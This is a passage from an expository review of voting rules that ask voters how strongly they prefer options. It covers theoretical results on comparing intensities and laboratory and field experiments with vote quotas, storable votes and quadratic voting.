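Each voter has the same preferences among lotteries in both halves of the table. Scaling to a sum of 1 reduces the influence of voters 1 to 3 over the choice between A and B because they also like C. Without C on the ballot, both conventions would select A by three to two.

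Setting each voter's best alternative at 1 and worst at 0 has a similar weakness. Suppose we add an alternative D that voters 1 to 3 place as far below B as B is below A, and that voters 4 and 5 rate equal to A. Voters 1 to 3 now give B 0.5 each. B's total rises to 3.5 while A's stays at 3, so adding D makes B win even though no voter prefers D to either A or B.

A deeper objection is that expected-utility numbers may not measure intensity. Someone who prefers a guaranteed B to a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C may like B almost as much as A, or may dislike gambling. Gerasimou notes that utilities derived from lotteries mix strength of preference with attitude to risk, and quotes Kenneth Arrow's question about utilitarianism, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

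### Results that need no comparison

The main impossibility theorems do not depend on a convention for comparing intensities between voters. Hylland's theorem refers only to which lotteries each voter prefers, and ex ante efficiency refers only to gains and losses that each voter can judge on their own scale. The weights in Kikuchi and Koriyama's proof only offset the choice of units, so they do not compare voters' intensities. If we multiply one voter's utilities by ten and divide that voter's weight by ten, the weighted sum still selects the same alternatives.

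Ex ante efficiency requires a comparison within each person. Before voters know their preferences, they must weigh what they would gain with one set of preferences against what they would lose with another, so the gains and losses need a common scale.

The same is true of Kim's improvement over ordinal rules. Because the voters are alike in advance and the rule treats them alike, raising total welfare also raises each voter's expected utility. In the two-voter example, each voter's expected utility rises from about 0.79 to 0.81.

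The example with unequal stakes from Azrieli and colleagues does require comparing intensities between people, because the cardinal rule benefits the two high-stakes voters at the third voter's expense. If the third voter's gains and losses counted as 100 instead of 1, the cardinal rule would yield 5 and unanimity 15. Welfare ratios also require such comparisons.

### Ranking the gaps

Gerasimou's ranked gaps offer a middle way, in which people answer questions such as whether they prefer A to B more than they prefer C to D. These questions involve no lotteries, so attitudes to risk need not affect the answers.

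In Gerasimou's example, three football fans will each receive a ticket to a different match. Fans 1 and 2 both want the first match most and the third least, while fan 3 wants the third most. The tickets are worth $2,000, $1,500 and $800 to fan 1, and $100, $40 and $20 to fan 2. Maximizing total dollar value gives the first match to fan 1, who would lose $500 by taking the second match instead, while fan 2 would lose only $60. But fan 1's dollar differences may be larger only because fan 1 is richer. Gerasimou's criterion gives the first match to fan 2, because the gap between the first two matches is larger than the gap between the last two for fan 2, but smaller for fan 1.

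This still requires a comparison between people. Gerasimou assumes that a gap that ranks higher in one person's list than in another's reflects a stronger preference, and defends this as treating everyone's list equally. This is a convention, like putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, though it requires less ability to quantify feelings. With three people and three items, some efficient assignment is always unbeaten by this standard, but with four or more, assignments can beat one another in a cycle, so the standard doesn't always settle which to choose.

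Asking a simpler question about intensity does not by itself make voters answer honestly. With three alternatives, ranking the gaps adds only one fact to an ordinary ranking, which is whether the second choice lies above or below the midpoint between the best and the worst. This is like the mark on Kim's ballot with the threshold at 0.5. In Kim's two-voter example, voters would be indifferent between the two marks at 0.75, so those with values between 0.5 and 0.75 would have a reason to lie.

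### When the goal is purely ordinal

A planner who distrusts all comparisons of intensity might judge outcomes by rankings alone. *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences* (Carroll 2018) shows that this planner can still need intensities to keep people honest.

Carroll's simplest example has one person, four outcomes and two lotteries. One lottery gives A or D with equal chances, and the other gives B or C with equal chances. The person has one of three rankings:

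| Ranking | Lottery the planner wants |
|---|---|
| A, D, B, C | A or D |
| B, C, A, D | B or C |
| A, B, C, D | Either |

The planner's goal depends only on the ranking. But a rule that uses only rankings must assign one of the lotteries to the ranking A, B, C, D. If A is worth 1 and D is worth 0, a person with this ranking prefers the lottery over B and C when B and C are worth more than 1 in total, and the lottery over A and D when they are worth less. Whichever lottery the rule assigns, some people with this ranking would submit a different ranking. Letting each person choose between the lotteries solves the problem, but the choice reveals something about the intensity of their preferences.

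The case for ordinal rules returns if voters are slightly unsure of their own intensities. Suppose each voter knows a little about the candidates' minor qualities. Learning what the others know would not change how a voter ranks the candidates, but it could change which lotteries over them the voter prefers. If the rule let one voter's preference between lotteries decide the outcome, the others could have a reason to misreport what they know to influence that preference.

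Carroll proves that if a planner with ordinal goals can achieve them despite any such dependence, an ordinal rule can achieve them too. The theorem requires at least two voters without ties in their rankings, and a mild technical condition on the goals. It holds even if the dependence must be very small. Honesty must be best for each voter whatever the others know, as long as the others are honest. Carroll finds no comparable result when honesty need only be best on average.

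The theorem does not apply to a planner who wants to maximise total utility, and Carroll considers it clear that such a planner should ask about intensities. Carroll also suggests a small use of intensities that doesn't require comparing them between people. Suppose four people all rank four objects in the order A, B, C, D. By default, each gets a random object. Alternatively, the first two people draw lots for A and D, and the other two draw lots for B and C. The planner switches to this alternative only if all four say they prefer it.

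Nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answer matters only when the other three have agreed to the switch, and when the switch happens it makes everyone better off by their own standards. But the first two people gain from it only if they value B and C together less than A and D together, and the other two gain only if they value B and C together more. If each person is equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, all four agree only one time in sixteen.

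## How people report intensities in experiments and votes

The theorems about intensity ballots assume that voters know their own utilities and cast whichever ballot serves them best. Real voters may exaggerate to get a better result, but they may also misjudge how strongly they feel. If they have a budget of votes, they may allocate it badly because the best strategy is hard to work out. A quota can limit deliberate exaggeration, but it doesn't help voters who can't put a number on how strongly they feel.

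To find out whether an intensity ballot raises welfare, researchers also need to know the voters' true utilities. In the laboratory they can set these utilities themselves, for example by promising to pay a participant 60 pence for winning a decision. Elsewhere they have to ask people how much an issue matters to them, or observe what they are willing to do about it.

### Exaggeration when it costs nothing

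Engelmann and Grimm (2008), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, tested how people behave when nothing discourages exaggeration. In each of 40 rounds, pairs of participants with opposing preferences chose between two versions of a joint project. Each participant's preferred version was worth either 30 or 60 pence to them, with equal probability, and only that participant knew which. Both then reported a weak or a strong preference. The stronger report won, and a coin toss settled ties.

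Because the two people in each pair always disagreed, an ordinal rule that treated them alike would have to be a coin toss, which would earn a pair 45 pence per decision on average. Always satisfying the stronger preference would earn them 52.5 pence. A coin toss scores 50% on Engelmann and Grimm's efficiency scale, which runs from 0% if the weaker preference always wins to 100% if the stronger one always does.

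They ran seven versions of the game with 148 participants in total:

| Version | Weak preferences reported honestly | Strong preferences reported honestly | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partner each round | 7% | 97% | 52% |
| New partner each round, at most 20 strong reports | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Same partner throughout | 12% | 98% | 55% |
| Same partner, true preferences revealed after each round | 6% | 99% | 52% |
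| Same partner, four projects per round | 19% | 92% | 57% |
| Random partners within a group of four | 13% | 98% | 56% |
| Chosen partners within a group of four | 31% | 94% | 62% |

When participants had a new partner each round and no quota, they called 93% of their weak preferences strong, and half of the 24 claimed a strong preference every time. Asking about intensities therefore achieved almost nothing. The case against intensities predicts this, since claiming a strong preference was always the best strategy.

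The quota changed this, achieving about three quarters of the possible gain over a coin toss, or average earnings of about 50.6 pence per decision. Some of the remaining lies were understatements. Some participants ran out of strong reports and had to understate their later preferences, while others said afterwards that they had held back strong reports for fear of using them up too quickly.

Without a quota, few pairs who dealt with each other repeatedly managed to stay honest, even though both gain if both are honest. Honesty did not improve when participants could see after each round whether their partner had lied, and some never trusted a partner again after a single lie. Participants also tended to overestimate their own honesty and underestimate that of others. Letting participants choose their partners helped somewhat, because those who understood the benefits of cooperation could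 find each other.

These results support the view that intensities help once people lose something by exaggerating, but the test was small and favourable to quotas. The quota matched the true odds exactly, and participants knew those odds. The 24 people who faced the quota formed only three independent groups, as did the 24 who played the same game without it. With so few groups, even the clearest possible difference between the two versions is significant only at the 10% level.

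### Vote budgets that people use imperfectly

Storable votes let people save votes for the decisions that matter most to them. To decide when to use one, voters have to guess how many votes others will cast now and later, so it was unclear whether ordinary people could use the system well. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested this in 13 sessions with 182 students at two Californian universities.

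The students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three yes-or-no proposals in succession. Each had one regular vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. When a proposal came up, a computer assigned each student a side to support and a value between 1 and 100 for winning. Students earned money in proportion to the total value of the decisions that went their way.

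Casella and colleagues compared the results with what the same groups would have earned if everyone had cast one vote on each proposal. On their welfare scale, 0% means every disagreement is decided at random, and 100% means the side with the higher total value always wins.

| Group size | Predicted welfare with one vote per proposal | Predicted welfare with storable votes | Average actual change |
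|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 37% or 53% | +38 points |
| 3 | 86% | 80% to 86% | −3 points |
| 6 | 81% | about 86% | +4 points |

The two predictions for pairs cover votes on two and three proposals. Storable votes produced higher welfare than ordinary votes in 10 of the 13 sessions, and the three exceptions all had groups of three. The theory predicted no advantage for storable votes in such groups, because leftover votes can distort the last decision. The losses in these sessions therefore reflect a weakness of the rule and aren't evidence that the students used it badly.

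With two voters and two proposals, the equilibrium strategy is to spend no bonus votes on the first proposal if it is worth less than 50 and both if it is worth more. The most common pattern among the students was instead to spend none at low values, one at intermediate values and two at high values.

This mistake did little harm because the students still cast more votes when more was at stake. Casella and colleagues measured the share of each student's decisions that would have to change for the student never to cast fewer votes when the value was higher. In the sessions with two proposals, this share was below 40% for 95 of 99 students, compared with 2 of 21 simulated voters who chose at random. In every session, it was below 10% for more than half of the students.

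With two voters, any strategy that consistently assigns more votes to higher values raises expected total welfare. Splitting the bonus votes can also help. If both voters spend no bonus votes when their value is below 33, one when it is between 33 and 66, and two when it is higher, they can expect 44% of the possible gain, compared with 37% in equilibrium. Each voter could do slightly better by deviating, but the pair would then be worse off overall.

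Engelmann and Grimm report a similar finding from an experiment by Rafael Hortala-Vallve and Aniol Llorente-Saguer, in which participants could divide their votes freely among several issues and knew all their intensities from the start. With two issues, participants generally voted as theory predicts. With more, they departed from the predictions more often but still came close to the predicted efficiency. These experiments are a reason to judge a rule by its outcomes, because people used their votes well enough to benefit without voting exactly as theory predicts.

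Such departures reduce efficiency more under some rules than others. *Flip a coin or vote?*, an experiment comparing several rules for group decisions, found that the theoretically optimal rule was less robust in its efficiency than simple majority voting. Participants were often unwilling to take part in more efficient mechanisms, and their willingness seemed to depend on how well a rule had worked in practice. A designer therefore cannot assume that the theoretically best rule will produce the best results or that voters will agree to use it.

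### Putting a number on a feeling

In these laboratory tests, the experimenters told participants how much they cared. Real voters have to judge this for themselves, and they can get it wrong even when they try to answer honestly.

Eric Budish and Judd Kessler studied such errors in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022), using business students' real preferences for course schedules. The students reported their preferences for use in a descendant of the Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudo-market, then chose between pairs of schedules. They tended to prefer the new system's schedules to those from the existing points auction, so their reports were accurate enough to be useful, but mistakes noticeably reduced the benefits. The students also found intensities harder to report than rankings. Because the experiment concerned separate goods, it is only indirect evidence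 of how well people could report intensities in a vote.

Survey researchers have examined the same problem for political opinions. They usually measure intensity with a Likert scale, on which respondents rate each proposal separately with answers such as "somewhat in favor" or "very strongly in favor." Under quadratic voting, an alternative method, respondents divide a fixed number of credits among all the proposals.

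In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) compared Likert and quadratic surveys on ten American policy proposals, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned registered voters to a Likert survey, a quadratic survey with 100 credits, or both in turn, and obtained 1,095, 1,048 and 1,055 completed responses respectively. Completion rates were similar, at 68% for the Likert survey and 65% for the other two groups. People who took only the quadratic survey spent an average of 132 seconds voting and revised their answers about five times, compared with 102 seconds and one revision for the Likert survey.

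Quadratic voting produced fewer extreme answers than the Likert scale, and opinions on most proposals looked more balanced. This is partly because quadratic voting gives each person a limited budget. Someone who cares equally about all ten proposals can cast only three votes on each, on a scale that goes up to ten, but can choose the strongest Likert answer every time. The more moderate answers therefore don't show that respondents reported their intensities more accurately.

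Respondents often chose the ends of the Likert scale even though they had no election to influence. Strategic voters are predicted to give only the highest and lowest scores, but a large share of extreme scores in a real election would be weak evidence of strategic exaggeration, because some voters might give the same scores without a strategic motive.

A better test of accuracy is whether the answers predict what people do when acting on an opinion takes money or effort. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) asked a representative sample of American citizens about ten policy issues, using one of three randomly assigned methods. One group used a Likert scale, another used the scale and also rated each issue's personal importance, and the third used quadratic voting with 100 credits. Respondents could then act on their opinions, such as by donating to a gun-control group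 or writing to a senator about the minimum wage.

The ordinary scale was reasonably good at identifying people who would act on their opinions. Adding the question about importance improved it, and quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement. It helped most by separating people who would all have chosen the same answer on a scale. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that some people who claim to support a policy strongly are only following their party's line, and that a limited budget makes them reveal which issues they really care about. Quadratic votes also differed between people who would benefit directly from a policy and people it would not affect, whereas Likert answers differed little.

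These results show that reported intensities contain usable information that a simple "for" or "against" leaves out, but not how people would report their intensities if the answers decided policy. Donations and letters are imperfect measures of intensity, since a respondent's income affects how much they can give. Cavaillé and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who each buy three votes for a proposal may not care about it equally.

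The size of the budget also matters. If it is too tight, people may reduce their votes on some issues almost at random to free up credits for others. *I can show what I really like* reports two randomised experiments with online workers, which also found an advantage for quadratic voting over Likert scales when respondents had enough credits and the aim was to learn their relative preferences under limited resources.

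### Votes on real proposals

Public bodies have begun to try these ballots. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* describes a pilot in Harlem in which residents voted on local spending proposals. The organisation, which offers to help officials run similar votes, concludes that online quadratic voting can be secure and practical for local government. This is evidence about running the vote. To judge whether it improved welfare, we would also need to know how strongly residents felt about the proposals and what another rule would have chosen.

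Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, made such a comparison using four propositions prepared for California's 2016 ballot, on bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. They recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them how they would vote. Each respondent also divided 100 points among the propositions according to their importance.

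They then randomly assigned respondents to one of two ballots. After excluding unusable responses, they had 306 people with a bonus vote to add to any one proposition, and 313 using a simplified form of quadratic voting. The second group could cast one ordinary vote on each of the four propositions, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or a single vote worth 2. Voting on fewer propositions therefore gave each vote more weight but reduced their total weight. To give the votes some consequence, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

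Participants again departed from theory. In the storable-votes group, 74% cast the bonus vote on the proposition to which they had given the most points. In the other group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although only 24% should have done so given their points. Casella and Sanchez's statistical analysis suggests that priorities guided most bonus votes, but that chance also had a considerable effect. The main problem was that participants used the ballot imperfectly, and there was little sign that they followed a systematic strategy.

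Neither ballot changed the result on any of the four propositions. But each group provided only one set of results, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections for each group. For each election, they drew the same number of respondents at random from the group, with some drawn more than once. They measured welfare by the points of the people who got the result they wanted, on a scale from 0% for random decisions to 100% if the side with more points always won.

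| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare with majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare with the intensity ballot | 85% | 98% |
| Elections with at least one minority victory | 35% | 30% |
| Share of those elections with lower welfare, using actual ballots | 28% | 36% |

The first three rows are averages over four assumptions about how people vote. One uses the ballots that respondents cast. With those ballots, storable votes recovered 29% of the welfare that majority voting had lost, and quadratic voting recovered 64%. Under the other three, simulated voters followed a statistical model of the respondents' behaviour, voted optimally, or had an equal chance of voting optimally or at random. Average welfare rose in every case.

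The simulation's design, however, produces part of the gains under those three assumptions, because the points that measure welfare also determine how the simulated voters cast their ballots. The simulations with actual ballots are a fairer test. Even there, the minority sometimes won when it should not have, though in most elections the minority won, welfare was at least as high as under majority voting. None of the differences in average welfare between the voting rules was statistically significant.

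The welfare measure is also uncertain. Respondents had no financial reason to allocate their points carefully, and because everyone got 100 points, the measure leaves out differences in how much people care about the four propositions overall. In the storable-votes group, supporters of the immigration proposition gave it more points, but opponents cast more of the bonus votes. The points or the votes may have misrepresented what some respondents cared about, or the mismatch may be chance, since it involved only a few people.

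The simulated elections also had only about 300 voters each. The immigration proposition failed by 129 votes to 125 in one group and by 136 to 130 in the other, so redrawing the respondents could easily reverse the result. With millions of voters, chance would reverse far fewer results, and an intensity ballot would mostly matter where the majority and the greater total intensity were clearly on opposite sides. In the original California data, they were on opposite sides for only one of the four propositions, immigration, and only in the storable-votes group.
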